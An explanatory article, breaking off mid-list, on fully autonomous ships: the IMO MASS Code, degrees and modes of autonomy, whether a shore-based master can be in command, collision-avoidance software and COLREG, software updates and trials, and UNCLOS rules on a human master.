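# Fully autonomous ships and whether anyone can be in command of them

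## What is a fully autonomous ship, and what is command?

A fully autonomous ship is one whose own computer system decides how it sails, including when to alter course for another vessel, when to slow down and how to return to the planned route. Regulators class it as a type of maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS), a category that also includes ships that people steer from land. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that makes the rules for international shipping, adopted its first safety code for MASS in May 2026.

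IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* took effect on 1 July 2026. It applies to cargo ships and is not yet mandatory. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that a mandatory version is due to be adopted by 1 July 2030 and to enter into force on 1 January 2032. Crewless and remotely operated commercial ships are still few, according to the same report, though trials are spreading. Under the Code, each ship has a human master, or captain, who is responsible for it at all times and may be ashore. A ship can therefore make its own decisions and still formally have somebody in command. Whether that person is really in command depends on what "autonomous" and "command" mean, and both are hard to define.

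### The four degrees

The older vocabulary comes from an exercise in reading treaties. In its "regulatory scoping exercise" of 2021, IMO went through the conventions in its care, on safety, collisions, training, search and rescue, liability and more. Its committees asked of each provision whether it would stop an autonomous ship from operating, would need amending or clarifying, could stay as it was, or had nothing to do with such ships. For that they needed a rough picture of the ships in question. IMO's *Autonomous shipping*, a background page from before the Code, lists the four "degrees of autonomy" that they used:

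- Degree one is a ship with automated processes and decision support. Seafarers on board run it. Some operations may go unsupervised for a time, with the crew ready to step in.
- Degree two is a remotely controlled ship with seafarers on board. Somebody at another location operates it, and the people on board can take over.
- Degree three is a remotely controlled ship with no seafarers on board.
- Degree four is a "fully autonomous ship", whose operating system "is able to make decisions and determine actions by itself".

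"Level 4" is a looser name for degree four.

The degrees on this list measure different things, though they look like steps on a single scale. Degrees two and three differ only in whether anyone is aboard. Degree four is instead defined by what makes the decisions. Its definition doesn't mention seafarers, so a degree-four ship could carry a crew of twenty.

Newspaper accounts often confuse three terms. "No crew" means that nobody is working aboard the ship, "remotely controlled" means that the person controlling it is somewhere else, and "autonomous" means that software rather than a person determines its actions. A harbour tug that an operator steers by joystick from an office has no crew, but it is not autonomous. A container ship is autonomous while software picks its manoeuvres around traffic, even with a full crew aboard. These distinctions matter for command. Removing the crew takes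 away the people who can observe and act on board, and remote control moves the person who decides, but only autonomy makes it doubtful whether a person is deciding at all.

Plain automation involves even less autonomy. An autopilot that holds a compass heading carries out an officer's decision. Ships have had autopilots for about a century, and nobody has questioned who was in command because of them.

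### Modes of operation

IMO left the ladder out of the Code. In the Code, it applies the word "autonomous" only to processes and equipment under specified conditions, never to a whole ship. A system counts as autonomous if its makers have designed and verified it to "determine control action(s) without human intervention". A control action can be acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision, or carrying out the decision. A system may therefore be autonomous in watching the horizon while a person chooses the manoeuvre.

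A "mode of operation" for each function of the ship replaces the degree. Each function is either autonomous or remotely operated, with or without persons on board. This separates the two questions that the old scale mixed. The ship's owner or designer writes the modes into a document called the concept of operations. It should show which functions are autonomous and which are remotely operated, which "agent" performs each one, which agent supervises it, and where each agent is. An agent can be a human or software, so one program can supervise another. The modes may change between phases of the voyage.

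Navigation alone has four sub-functions: planning the voyage, keeping track of the surroundings, avoiding collisions and groundings, and following and monitoring the route. Any of them can be autonomous while a person handles the rest.

Some of the press missed the change. Morgan (2026), in *IMO Adopts MASS Code*, wrote on the shipping news site gCaptain that the Code "covers four degrees of autonomy", and described each one. On the same site, Schuler (2026), in *IMO Adopts First-Ever Global Rules for Autonomous Ships*, wrote that the "MASS framework" defines four levels, which could mean the Code or the 2021 exercise. The Code does not support Morgan's claim. The word "degree" appears three times in the Code, including its annexes. One use is in the definition of a MASS as a ship which, "to a varying degree", can operate independently of human interaction. The other two concern openness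 with the authorities during testing and the amount of detail a document needs. The model certificates and their attached forms have no box for a degree of autonomy.

Morgan has a point in a looser sense, since ships from degree two upwards could all apply for the same certificate. Degree one ships are a more doubtful case because, under the preamble to the Code, enhanced automation alone does not make a ship a MASS.

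Shahbakhsh (2026), in *Stop talking about degrees of autonomy*, a commentary for the trade association Shipping Australia, argues that the old terms should be dropped altogether. She says a single label makes autonomy look more fixed and hierarchical than it is, and does not help a port that needs to know who has authority during the approach or how control passes between ship and shore. This seems right as a point about certification, since IMO has not created a level 4 certificate and so no ship will hold one.

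"Degree four" is still a useful term, though its use is narrower than before. During parts of some voyages, software will perform every navigation sub-function the ship needs at that time, including choosing manoeuvres. The 2021 wording, in which the operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself, fits those periods. The term can therefore name a condition that a ship can enter and leave several times a day. This is also the condition in which it is hardest to say whether anyone is in command, and it would be easy to overlook without a name.

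### One voyage

As a hypothetical example, a small container ship with nobody aboard shuttles between two ports sixty miles apart. Its remote operations centre (ROC) is near the first port. An ROC is a place away from the ship where people, called remote operators, can operate some or all of the ship's functions. The IMO Code comes with a form for recording who does what in each phase. The entries for two of this ship's functions might read as follows.

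| Phase | Function | Mode | Who performs it | Who supervises it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving port | Avoiding collisions | Remotely operated | Remote operator, ashore | Master, ashore |
| Leaving port | Running the engine | Autonomous | Software, on board | Remote operator, ashore |
| Open water | Avoiding collisions | Autonomous | Software, on board | Remote operator, ashore |
| Open water | Running the engine | Autonomous | Software, on board | Second program, on board, with alerts to shore |
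| Entering port | Avoiding collisions | Remotely operated | Remote operator, ashore | Master, ashore |
| Entering port | Running the engine | Autonomous | Software, on board | Remote operator, ashore |

In the old terminology, this ship is at degree three in the harbour and at degree four an hour later. The only change on board is in what picks the next manoeuvre.

The arrangement holds only inside the ship's operational envelope, a description of the whole ship's capabilities and limits. The envelope covers the waters the ship may use, the wind and waves it can handle, the reach of its radio links and the density of traffic. For traffic, the guidance annexed to the Code suggests a cap on the number of ships within six nautical miles. Each system also has an operational design domain, the conditions in which it works as intended.

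If fog comes down in open water, the cameras that help to identify other vessels are outside their design domain. The radar is still within its own, and if the designers allowed for this, the ship as a whole is still inside its envelope. IMO calls this a degraded state, and the voyage continues. If the radio link to shore then fails as well, in waters where the envelope requires one, the ship has left its envelope and should enter a fallback state, which the designers have defined in advance. It might slow down until it can barely steer, or it might anchor. It should also notify the remote operators that it is doing so. This is difficult when the link itself has failed, although the operators can infer something from the loss of contact. If the fallback state cannot contain the problem, contingency plans come next. A ship that is outside its envelope and has not reached a fallback state is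 in what the Code calls an "unsafe state".

A person did choose that the ship should slow down or anchor, but they made that choice at a desk, perhaps years before, for a general kind of situation. Nobody was making a choice when the fog closed in and the link dropped.

### Command, control and the watch

On an ordinary ship, the master has overall command and answers for the ship's safe operation. The master rarely steers and is often not on the bridge, but remains in command while eating, doing paperwork or sleeping on a long passage.

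The officer of the watch navigates on the master's behalf, usually for four hours at a time. Keeping the watch means continuously looking out, checking the ship's position and assessing traffic. The officer may alter course or speed for another vessel without asking the master. Even when the master is on the bridge, the officer stays in charge of navigation until the master explicitly says that he or she is taking over and both have understood this.

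Standing orders connect the two. They are the master's written instructions to the officers on how to handle the ship and when to call the master. A typical set might tell the officer to call if visibility falls below three miles, if another ship looks likely to pass within one mile, if equipment fails, or whenever in doubt. The last instruction relies on the officer to notice that something is wrong before any of the other conditions has occurred.

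Near a port, a local expert called a pilot often comes aboard to direct the ship's movements through waters the master may never have seen. In most ports the master remains in command and can overrule the pilot. The IMO Code lists pilots among the "third parties" who deal with an autonomous ship without being involved in its operation, and it is not obvious what other role they could have on a ship with no bridge.

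Control is narrower than command. IMO defines control in the Code as "purposeful action on or in a process, to meet specified objectives". Turning a wheel and setting an engine's revolutions are both control. The master routinely hands control to others while remaining in command. The definition does not require a human, so software can have control of a ship as the Code defines it.

Command, which the master is supposed to keep, has no such definition. The Code's provisions use the words "master" and "command", but its chapter of definitions includes neither. The chapter's 44 entries do include "control", which software can have, as well as "control action", "control station", "override" and "remote operator". The omission is a little surprising because, according to IMO's background page, the scoping exercise had marked the meaning of "master", "crew" and "responsible person" as a high-priority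 issue five years earlier, particularly at degrees three and four.

### Three parts of command

In ordinary usage, a person in command of a ship has three things, each of which can be tested for with a question.

The first is authority, the right to decide what the ship does. When orders conflict on an ordinary ship, the master's order overrides those of the officers, the pilot and, where safety is at stake, the company that owns the ship.

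Responsibility is the duty to answer for the ship. After a collision, whoever is responsible has to explain to the owner, the flag state (the country where the ship is registered) and perhaps a court why it sailed as it did.

Practical power is the ability to make a decision take effect. A person has it if deciding differently now would change what the ship does. Besides a working switch, they need to know that there is something to decide, understand it well enough to choose, and have time for the choice to matter.

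At sea, authority, responsibility and practical power usually go together, so seafarers seldom need to distinguish them. Even a sleeping master has all three, keeping practical power because a trained officer knows when to telephone and the bridge is a short flight of stairs away. But the three can separate. A hijacker who locks the master in a cabin takes practical power over the ship, while the master keeps the authority. A shipowner may have to pay for a collision that the crew caused, which is a form of responsibility, but nobody says that the shipowner was in command at the time.

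The software of an autonomous ship can be compared to an officer of the watch, with the operational envelope as its standing orders and the master asleep as usual. The two arrangements differ in three clear ways, though how much the differences matter is harder to judge. A radio link replaces the stairs between the master and the bridge. The software calls the master when a set condition is met, while an officer would call when in doubt. And an engineer who has never met the master may now choose settings that the master used to write into the standing orders, such as the closest distance at which the ship may pass another.

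If a ship makes its own decisions, it is an open question which of the three parts of command any person still holds. A rule can give a person responsibility by naming them in a document, and it can give authority in much the same way. It cannot give practical power, which depends on the communications link, the screen, the traffic and the time available. The master of a degree-four ship might therefore legally hold authority and responsibility but be unable to change anything the ship does in the two minutes that matter. Or good equipment and careful procedures might keep all three together, as the telephone by the bunk does now.

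## How does such a ship decide, predict traffic and learn?

A master ashore can change a decision only if he or she can anticipate it. Anyone's practical power over a fully autonomous ship therefore depends partly on how the ship makes decisions and whether that process changes over time.

In most designs, sensors detect what is nearby, and software joins the detections into tracks, predicts where each vessel is going, works out which traffic rule applies and picks a manoeuvre. The steering and engine controls then carry it out. These steps repeat continually, so the plan can change while the ship is still turning. The traffic rules come from COLREG, the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. In its Code, IMO expects autonomous ships to comply with COLREG and gives them no privilege over conventional ones.

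### Sensing and tracking

Radar sends out radio pulses and uses their echoes to measure the distance and direction of whatever reflects them. It works at night and in fog, but a small wooden boat returns only a faint echo, and rain and waves also produce echoes. The automatic identification system (AIS) is a radio broadcast of a ship's name, position, course and speed. It is precise when the sender's equipment works properly, but it doesn't show the many small craft that carry no transmitter. Cameras, including thermal ones for the dark, help identify the type of vessel, which matters because a cargo ship must normally keep clear of a vessel that is fishing or under sail.

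*MEGURI2040 Fully Autonomous Ship Program* (2026), by the Japanese shipping company NYK, describes a national project in which NYK plays a leading part. The navigation system that NYK chose for a new car carrier combines AI image recognition with automatic analysis of radar targets. It displays collision risks, plans a route to avoid them and steers the ship along it, under the crew's supervision.

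Tracking software has to match the detections that belong to the same vessel. Radar and AIS may place one ship at two positions a hundred metres apart, and the software must not count it twice. It estimates each vessel's course and speed from how its track moves, and every later step depends on those estimates.

### A crossing encounter

Officers and software both judge an encounter by two numbers. The closest point of approach (CPA) is the distance at which two ships will pass if neither changes course or speed. The time to closest point of approach (TCPA) is how long that will take. If r is the other ship's position relative to one's own ship, and w is its velocity relative to one's own ship, then:

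TCPA = −(r · w) / |w|²

CPA = |r + w × TCPA|

The dot means the product of the two eastward parts plus the product of the two northward parts. The bars mean the length of what is between them.

Suppose that the small container ship from the earlier example is in open water, steering north at 12 knots. Another ship is 6 nautical miles away on a bearing of 045°, steering west at 12 knots. This puts it 4.24 miles east and 4.24 miles north of the container ship. Relative to the container ship, it moves west at 12 knots because of its own motion and south at 12 knots because of the container ship's, so the two ships close at 17.0 knots. In the formula, r · w is −101.8 and |w|² is 288, which gives a TCPA of 0.354 hours, or 21.2 minutes. By then the other ship will have moved 4.24 miles west and 4.24 miles south relative to the container ship, so the CPA is zero and the ships collide.

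An officer could reach the same conclusion without any arithmetic, because the other ship would stay on the same bearing while it got bigger.

Next the software classifies the encounter as a crossing, which COLREG treats differently from overtaking or meeting head-on. Under Rule 15, when two ships under engine cross with a risk of collision, the one that has the other on its starboard (right-hand) side must keep out of the way. If it can, it should avoid passing ahead of the other. The container ship must therefore give way. Rule 17 requires the other ship, the stand-on ship, to keep its course and speed.

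Both rules apply only while the ships are in sight of one another. In fog, no ship has the duty to stand on, so the software must assess the visibility before it can tell which rule applies. The 1972 drafters did not have to consider whether a ship counts as "in sight" when it is seen only by a camera that nobody is watching.

The container ship might now turn 30° to starboard and pass behind the other. The table shows the results of that turn and of several moves the other ship might make. In these calculations, both ships stay at 12 knots and turn instantly, although real ships take time to turn.

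| Container ship steers | Other ship steers | Closest distance | Time until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000° (no change) | 270° (no change) | 0 miles | 21.2 minutes |
| 030° (30° to starboard) | 270° (no change) | 1.55 miles | 16.7 minutes |
| 000° (no change) | 300° (30° to starboard) | 1.55 miles | 29.0 minutes |
| 030° (30° to starboard) | 300° (30° to starboard) | 3.00 miles | 18.4 minutes |
| 030° (30° to starboard) | 240° (30° to port) | 0 miles | 15.5 minutes |

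Turning early increases the passing distance. If the container ship makes the same 30° turn ten minutes later, the closest distance is only 0.82 miles, which limits how long the ship can wait for an answer from shore.

### Why prediction is hard

In the last row of the table, both ships turn to avoid a collision, but their turns cancel each other out and they still collide, nearly six minutes sooner.

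The simplest way to predict another ship's path is to extend its present course and speed in a straight line, as CPA and TCPA calculations do. Other methods use past AIS tracks, which can show, for instance, that ferries usually turn at a certain buoy. Weathernews, a Japanese forecasting company that takes part in MEGURI2040, lists "prediction of future behavior" among the functions of that project's system. But a ship's path also depends on what its officer thinks the neighbouring ships are about to do, which past tracks cannot show.

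Rule 17 makes this worse. The stand-on ship must at first hold its course and speed so that the give-way ship can plan how to avoid it. It may act as soon as it becomes apparent that the give-way ship is not taking appropriate action, and it must act once the ships are so close that the give-way ship alone cannot prevent a collision. COLREG gives no distance or time for either stage, so the officer on the stand-on ship must judge when the other ship is clearly failing to act, and may judge this differently from one day to the next.

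The container ship's software is then predicting an officer who is trying to predict the software. If the container ship starts to turn just after the officer has stopped expecting it to, the officer may already have ordered a turn. Rule 17 requires a stand-on ship in a crossing to avoid turning to port for a ship on its own port side, if circumstances allow, which should exclude the case in the last row of the table. But the software cannot count on the officer to comply. According to *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), an analysis of 513 reported collisions found that breaches of COLREG were the largest contributing factor.

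Small measurement errors add to the difficulty. In the worked encounter, an error of either one knot in the other ship's speed or five degrees in its course turns a CPA of zero into one of about a quarter of a mile.

### What the ship does not hear

Seafarers also learn each other's intentions by ear. Under COLREG, one short whistle blast from a ship under engine power means that it is altering course to starboard, two mean that it is altering course to port, and three mean that its engines are going astern. Five or more short, rapid blasts mean that the officer does not understand what the other ship is doing, or doubts that it is doing enough to avoid a collision. In fog, ships sound longer blasts to signal their presence. Officers also talk by VHF, the short-range marine radio, and may agree to pass in a way that radar and AIS data would not suggest.

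Many autonomous navigation systems cannot interpret such signals. In the crossing encounter, five short blasts from the stand-on ship would be a warning that its officer may soon act under Rule 17. Software that cannot detect the blasts would keep predicting a straight course just when the ship had become least likely to hold one.

Rule 5 requires a proper lookout at all times "by sight and hearing" and by all other available means. A ship with only radar, AIS and cameras does not meet that requirement by itself. Microphones and a radio relay can carry the sound to a remote operator, who then becomes part of the lookout. Software can also transcribe speech, but it is harder to make a reliable prediction from a noisy, half-finished exchange between two officers, or to decide whether to agree to what one of them proposes.

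### Choosing the manoeuvre

In the Code, IMO expects decisions to alter course or speed to be timely and within the ship's safe limits. It also expects an avoiding action not to create another intolerable risk, such as turning away from one ship into the path of a second. IMO does not prescribe a planning method, and designers meet these expectations in several ways, some of which are easier for a supervisor to inspect than others.

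A rule-based planner follows instructions written by engineers. One might be, "If a ship is crossing from starboard, the CPA is under one mile and the TCPA is under twenty minutes, turn 30° to starboard." Anyone who can read the instructions can predict the turn, and can later find in a log which instruction applied. When several ships are near, the instruction for one may conflict with the instruction for another. Engineers can add priorities and exceptions, but after a few hundred of those, someone who can read the list may still be unable to predict the result.

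Model predictive control uses a mathematical model of how the ship turns and slows down to simulate possible manoeuvres over the coming minutes. For each manoeuvre, the software adds up penalties for passing too close, breaking COLREG and losing time. It starts the manoeuvre with the lowest total, then repeats the calculation moments later with updated positions. A supervisor can inspect the predicted paths and the totals. The relative weights of the penalties are harder to assess, because few people have a feel for how many metres of passing distance should be worth a minute's delay. Because the software keeps replanning, the ship may not complete the manoeuvre shown on the screen.

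Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation*, point out that the computing load of model predictive control can rise steeply with denser traffic and longer forecasts. Their planner uses a quicker, geometric method called velocity obstacles. For each ship whose CPA and TCPA fall below set limits, it marks off a cone of velocities that would lead to a collision if that ship held its course. It then chooses a velocity outside all the cones, on the side that COLREG requires, that is closest to the one the autonomous ship would have had without traffic. If there is none, the autonomous ship slows to a stop. To avoid shallow water, the planner covers each shoal on the chart with circles and treats them like stationary ships.

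Errors in the tracks make the cones wider. In the crossing encounter, the container ship must turn at least about 19° to pass a mile or more from the other ship without changing speed. Allowing for a quarter-mile error in the other ship's position raises this minimum to 24°. One advantage of this method is that a supervisor could check either figure by hand.

Asking for the closest safe velocity can produce a change too small for other ships to notice, though. For the same encounter and the same one-mile margin, without the allowance for error, Patil and colleagues' formula gives a turn of only about 10° and a drop in speed from 12 knots to 9.8. The ships would pass safely if the other held its course. But Rule 8 of COLREG calls for changes large enough for another ship to notice readily. An officer on the other ship could easily miss one this small, and might conclude that the container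 ship was doing nothing and start to act under Rule 17. Adding a term to the formula that favours more visible manoeuvres would probably be worth the lost time.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to manoeuvre by practising in many simulated encounters, rather than following manoeuvres that someone has written down. It earns points for reaching its destination and loses them for near misses or breaking the rules, and an algorithm adjusts it until its scores are high. The result, called a policy, is usually a neural network that takes in the traffic situation and outputs a change of course or speed. An inspector can examine the scoring scheme, the practice encounters and the test results, but the network contains no list of reasons for its choices. Patil and colleagues name this lack of transparency and the need for large amounts of training data as obstacles to using such methods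 where safety is at stake.

Recent papers address both how these systems are trained and how a supervisor can inspect their decisions. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) trains ship planners using falsification, an automatic search for cases in which a system breaks a stated requirement. *Sim2Sea* (2026) is about moving a policy from a simulator to a real vessel in congested waters, where it may meet waves and sensor faults that the simulator lacked. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) takes up contrastive explanations, which tell the supervisor why the ship made one manoeuvre rather than another, such as turning to starboard instead of slowing down. Such an explanation is useful only if it reflects what the software actually computed, because a plausible story produced afterwards could make the supervisor more confident without making them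 better informed.

### Good seamanship

A planner must do more than apply every steering rule correctly to satisfy COLREG. Under Rule 2, complying with the other rules does not excuse a ship, or its owner, master or crew, for neglecting a precaution that the "ordinary practice of seamen" or the special circumstances of the case may require. A ship may also have to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger.

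No list sets out the ordinary practice of seamen. It includes slowing down before a blind bend, keeping away from a ferry that is about to leave its berth, and giving a cluster of small fishing boats more room than the calculated minimum. After an accident, a court decides what good seamanship required, often with advice from experienced mariners.

One side of the dispute holds that software cannot meet such a standard. The drafters wrote for people, and they used words such as "ordinary" and "special" because they could not foresee every case. A program can follow only its instructions or examples, while Rule 2 matters most in situations they do not cover. *Review of Explainable Decision Support* gives this view some support. It finds that many provisions of COLREG remain ambiguous and that checking whether an algorithm applies them reliably is still a major safety challenge.

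The other side replies that Rule 2 requires precautions, however they are chosen. If slowing before a blind bend is good seamanship, a ship that always slows there meets the requirement, unlike a tired officer who forgets. Designers can also translate vague language into numbers. The same review describes the use of fuzzy logic, a method for handling matters of degree, to turn distance, speed and manoeuvrability into grades such as "slightly adjust" and "strongly avoid".

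The second argument is convincing for precautions that somebody has thought of in advance, but much less so for special circumstances, which are mostly ones nobody has anticipated. Designers can make these rarer by keeping the ship in familiar waters, and they can leave the rest to people. MEGURI2040 does the latter. Its project director, Satoru Kuwahara, told NYK that the design lets people intervene when traffic is congested and the risk of collision is high, or when the system becomes less stable. So in at least one leading project, complying with much of Rule 2 still depends on a person being able to step in.

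### Three meanings of learning

People who say that an autonomous ship "learns" may mean any of several things, and the differences matter to whoever supervises it.

Training before release is the most familiar kind of learning. Engineers adjust a system on recorded or simulated examples, test it, and install a fixed version that does not keep learning. A supervisor may not be able to explain why the software chooses one manoeuvre over another, but after watching it for a few months can often predict what it will do, much as a master gets to know a new officer. The software behaves unexpectedly mainly in situations unlike its training examples.

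Engineers collect data from the ships, correct faults, perhaps retrain a network, and install the new software in port between voyages. The update may make the ship safer but also make the supervisor's experience with it outdated. If the old version turned at four miles and the new one turns at three, a remote operator who hasn't heard about the change will see the ship stay on course past the usual distance and wonder whether it has failed. Good release notes and simulator time would help operators learn the new behavior.

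Learning during operation means that the software changes how it makes decisions while the ship is under way. The software would then differ from the version that engineers tested, and two sister ships could come to handle the same encounter differently. Unless the designers kept the changes within tight bounds, a supervisor's past experience would become a less reliable guide to the ship's behavior over time. The adjustments that a steering system makes for wind, current or cargo are different because they change how the ship carries out a turn but not the reasons for turning.

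There is little evidence on what real ships use. Training perception systems before release is well established. eBlue Economy's *autonomous boxship trial concluded in japan* reports that the container ship *Suzaku* used deep learning technology from the Israeli company Orca AI in a 2022 trial. NYK describes AI image recognition in its newer system. Neither account makes clear whether the part that chooses manoeuvres was also trained or whether engineers wrote it by hand.

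Commercial approval seems to favour systems that stay fixed once approved. The Maritime Executive's *Japan and South Korea Advance Autonomous Navigation* (2026) reports that DNV, a Norwegian body that checks ships and their equipment against technical standards, has approved HiNAS Control, a South Korean navigation support system, as a series product, so shipowners can install it without further verification. That makes sense only if each copy behaves like the one DNV examined, and a copy that kept learning at sea would gradually come to behave differently. The developers of these projects don't describe any of them as learning to navigate while under way.

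### When the software changes

In the Code, IMO has no provision specifically about machine learning, so its general provisions on software have to cover all three kinds. They contain several separate triggers:

- Any change of software, hardware, operation or management should lead to a fresh evaluation of the ship's concept of operations.
- If a change to the original assumptions, systems or equipment alters the concept of operations, the owner or developer should repeat the part of the risk assessment that it affects. The flag state's maritime authority may decide how much work this takes.
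- A major modification should lead to an additional survey. Updates that may affect the compatibility, security or stability of a software system can count as major.

IMO's example of a reason to review the approval is adding a second ship to a remote operations centre approved for one. That change is easier to spot than a retrained planner. Suppose an update makes the ship turn later for crossing traffic. The concept of operations may still list collision avoidance as "autonomous, on board" and need no amendment, and the software may be as compatible, secure and stable as before. On a narrow reading, the owner would have to review that document but would not have to repeat the risk assessment or have a survey, even though a supervisor needs to know about the change.

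Other provisions support a stricter reading. Software should be tested throughout its life, perform consistently with its objectives, and be explainable "for all decision-making processes". The ship should keep records of its automated decisions for at least 30 days. An authority that took these provisions seriously would ask for new tests after any update that changed the ship's manoeuvres. An operator could make this easier by stating in the concept of operations when the ship acts and how closely it may pass others, so that a change in either would be visible in the document.

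Learning during operation fits poorly with the Code, whether or not each adjustment counts as a change of software. If it does, the owner would have to re-evaluate the concept of operations continually, and if it does not, the ship's behaviour could drift a long way without triggering a re-evaluation. The Code does not forbid such systems, but it is hard to see how one could be approved under it unless the developer set limits in advance on how the software may change.

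### Tests at sea

A useful test of autonomous navigation would record how many encounters the ship had with other vessels, how closely it passed them, how often it broke a rule and how often a person stepped in. Published accounts of recent sea trials rarely include all four figures, and some of their most impressive numbers measure something else.

Samsung Heavy Industries, a South Korean shipbuilder, tested its autonomous system on a large container ship of the Taiwanese company Evergreen between 25 August and 6 September 2025. According to PortNews' *ClassNK to verify real-world AI fuel savings with Evergreen and Samsung Heavy*, the ship sailed about 10,000 kilometres from Oakland to Kaohsiung. The system analysed the weather every three hours, issued 104 items of navigation guidance and carried out 224 automatic control manoeuvres. The voyage was probably not a long test of collision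 avoidance. Thirteen days contain exactly 104 periods of three hours, so the guidance looks like a regular weather update. PortNews gives the benefit as a fuel saving of undisclosed size and does not connect any of the 224 manoeuvres with another ship.

Lloyd's Register, a British counterpart of DNV, tested perception by placing an assessor on a container ship for a five-day voyage from Gioia Tauro in Italy to Malta by way of Montenegro. The 828-nautical-mile route included the busy Strait of Messina. The assessor compared what Orca AI's cameras detected with radar, AIS and the crew's lookout. The cameras picked up some small and nearby craft that the other equipment did not always show. The test measured precision, the share of detections that were real objects, and recall, the share of real objects that the system detected. These are the right measures, but Computer Weekly's *Lloyds Register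 evaluates AI-based nautical navigation* gives no value for either. The crew navigated the ship, so the voyage tested only perception, the first step in autonomous navigation.

Orca AI has also published results from five ships of Eastern Pacific Shipping, a company in Singapore, over more than 130,000 nautical miles. PortNews' *Singapore shipowner Eastern Pacific Shipping expands Orca AI navigation system* reports that close encounters fell by 48 per cent per 1,000 miles and that the average minimum passing distance rose by 10 per cent. The sample is large and the outcome is the one that matters, but the figures come from the seller, and here too officers chose the manoeuvres. Some of the improvement may have come from officers taking more care because managers ashore could review their encounters.

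The Maritime Executive's *Rotterdam Demonstration Marks Milestone in Autonomous Inland Shipping* describes a trip in which software steered the *Letitia*, a 135-metre inland container vessel. The ship left its berth, sailed through the port of Rotterdam among regular traffic and docked at another terminal. The demonstration shows that software can complete such a trip in a crowded harbour at least once, but not how often it would succeed, since there is no count of encounters or interventions.

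The *Suzaku* trial of 2022 is older but more informative. The ship sailed from Tokyo Bay to Ise Bay and back in 40 hours, with its autonomous system active 99 per cent of the time. eBlue Economy reports that it made 107 automatic avoidance manoeuvres on the outward leg, and the programme director put the number of ships avoided at 400 to 500. The remaining one per cent comes to 24 minutes, slightly longer than the crossing encounter above takes from start to collision. We would learn more about the system from what happened in those minutes than from the rest of the voyage.

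The Nippon Foundation's *World's 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026) reports that four ships in MEGURI2040, which the foundation runs, have passed an inspection by Japan's transport ministry. The inspection checks that the sensors, route planners and other components work properly. The foundation gives neither the pass mark nor the results, so outsiders can't tell how well the ships performed.

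### Tests in simulation

Simulators allow many more encounters, including ones too dangerous to stage at sea. MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute, ran the navigation software VOYAGER AI through 55 benchmark scenarios that DNV had drawn up. These covered head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters with one or more other ships, and the return to the planned route afterwards, according to MarineLink's *Robosys Validates VOYAGER AI Maritime Autonomy Software*. MARIN added fishing fleets, randomly generated encounters and dense traffic based on AIS records. It scored the software for safety, compliance with COLREG and predictability, which matters to the officers of other ships and to the supervisor ashore. MarineLink does not give the scores.

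Patil and colleagues tested their planner on the Imazu scenarios, a standard set of encounters, and report that its manoeuvres were safe and followed the rules. Using the same scenarios lets researchers compare planners, but designers can also tune a planner to them, and it may then do worse in other traffic.

Simulation is least able to reproduce what makes traffic hard to predict, which is how the officers on other ships will behave. A simulated ship reacts only as its programmers have arranged. If it always holds its course, as the stand-on ship does in the second row of the table above, a planner can earn a perfect score without being tested against an officer who loses patience and turns to port. IMO recommends simulations or model tests before a full-scale trial of the ship, but under the Code they should not replace that trial.

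## Does the law of the sea require a human master?

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), the 1982 treaty that sets out what countries may and must do at sea, requires the flag State to ensure that somebody is in charge of the ship, even if software steers it well. IMO's more detailed rules operate within this framework. IMO can revise a code in a few years, but amending UNCLOS is slow and difficult, so a requirement for a human master would be much harder to remove from the treaty than from an IMO code.

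### Article 94

Article 94 lists the flag State's duties. Its first paragraph requires every State to "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control" over ships flying its flag in administrative, technical and social matters. Jurisdiction here means the legal power to make and enforce rules for the ship. The second paragraph extends this jurisdiction to the ship's "master, officers and crew".

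Under the fourth paragraph, the State must ensure that each ship is "in the charge of a master and officers who possess appropriate qualifications", particularly in seamanship, navigation, communications and marine engineering. The crew's qualifications and numbers must suit the ship's type, size, machinery and equipment. The fifth paragraph requires these measures to conform to "generally accepted" international regulations, procedures and practices, most of which come from IMO.

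UNCLOS does not define "master". The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties gives a treaty's words their ordinary meaning, read in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Article 94 might require the master to be human, to be aboard, or to actually direct the ship. These are separate requirements, and the text supports some better than others.

The law of the sea supports a human master fairly strongly. Article 94 requires the master to have qualifications in seamanship and navigation, which States certify in individuals, whereas they approve software as equipment. It also treats jurisdiction over the master as separate from jurisdiction over the ship. A State can prosecute a person or suspend their certificate, but software is already part of the ship, so jurisdiction over a software master would add nothing. *Remote Master and Autonomous Navigation* (Halog, 2023) finds the same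 idea in history and in national law, where the master is a natural person responsible for the ship and for the people and property on it. Extending "master" to software would mean stretching "qualifications" and "jurisdiction" as well, although meanings can change, as "computer" did when it stopped being a job title.

The treaty does not specify where the master must be. Halog accepts this but concludes, for practical reasons, that a remote operator is not currently a master in the treaty's sense. Radio delays are dangerous when a ship must respond within seconds, an operator ashore cannot inspect the ship before it sails or enforce pollution rules on board, and port authorities have nobody present to hold accountable. These difficulties are real, but doing parts of the job badly does not stop someone from being the master, just as a master who is too ill to inspect the hold is still the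 master. The concern about pollution rules is also weaker for a ship with no crew, since few people, if any, would be aboard to break them.

Supporters of crewless ships can also argue that, because the number of crew must be appropriate for the ship's equipment, the appropriate number aboard might be zero for some equipment. But the same sentence requires "each ship" to have a master, with no similar allowance for equipment.

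A ship must be "in the charge of" a master while it sails, so merely naming someone on a form would not satisfy the requirement. The master need not make every decision, however, since a ship is still lawfully in the master's charge while the master sleeps. The phrase does little to clarify whether a person who supervises software and almost never intervenes is in charge. National law is more useful on that question.

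### What national lawyers told CMI

The Comité Maritime International (CMI), a federation of national maritime law associations, sent its members a questionnaire on unmanned ships in March 2017. In a later newsletter, CMI's *IWG on MASS* (2023), its working group described the response as good. The group had asked whether a crewless cargo ship would count as a ship, whether Article 94 was an obstacle, and whether sailing without human supervision would breach the duty of good seamanship. It also proposed three candidates for master and asked whether national law would accept them:

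- the "chief on-shore remote-controller"
- the "chief pre-programmer" of an autonomous ship
- another designated person who is responsible on paper but not immediately involved in operating the ship.

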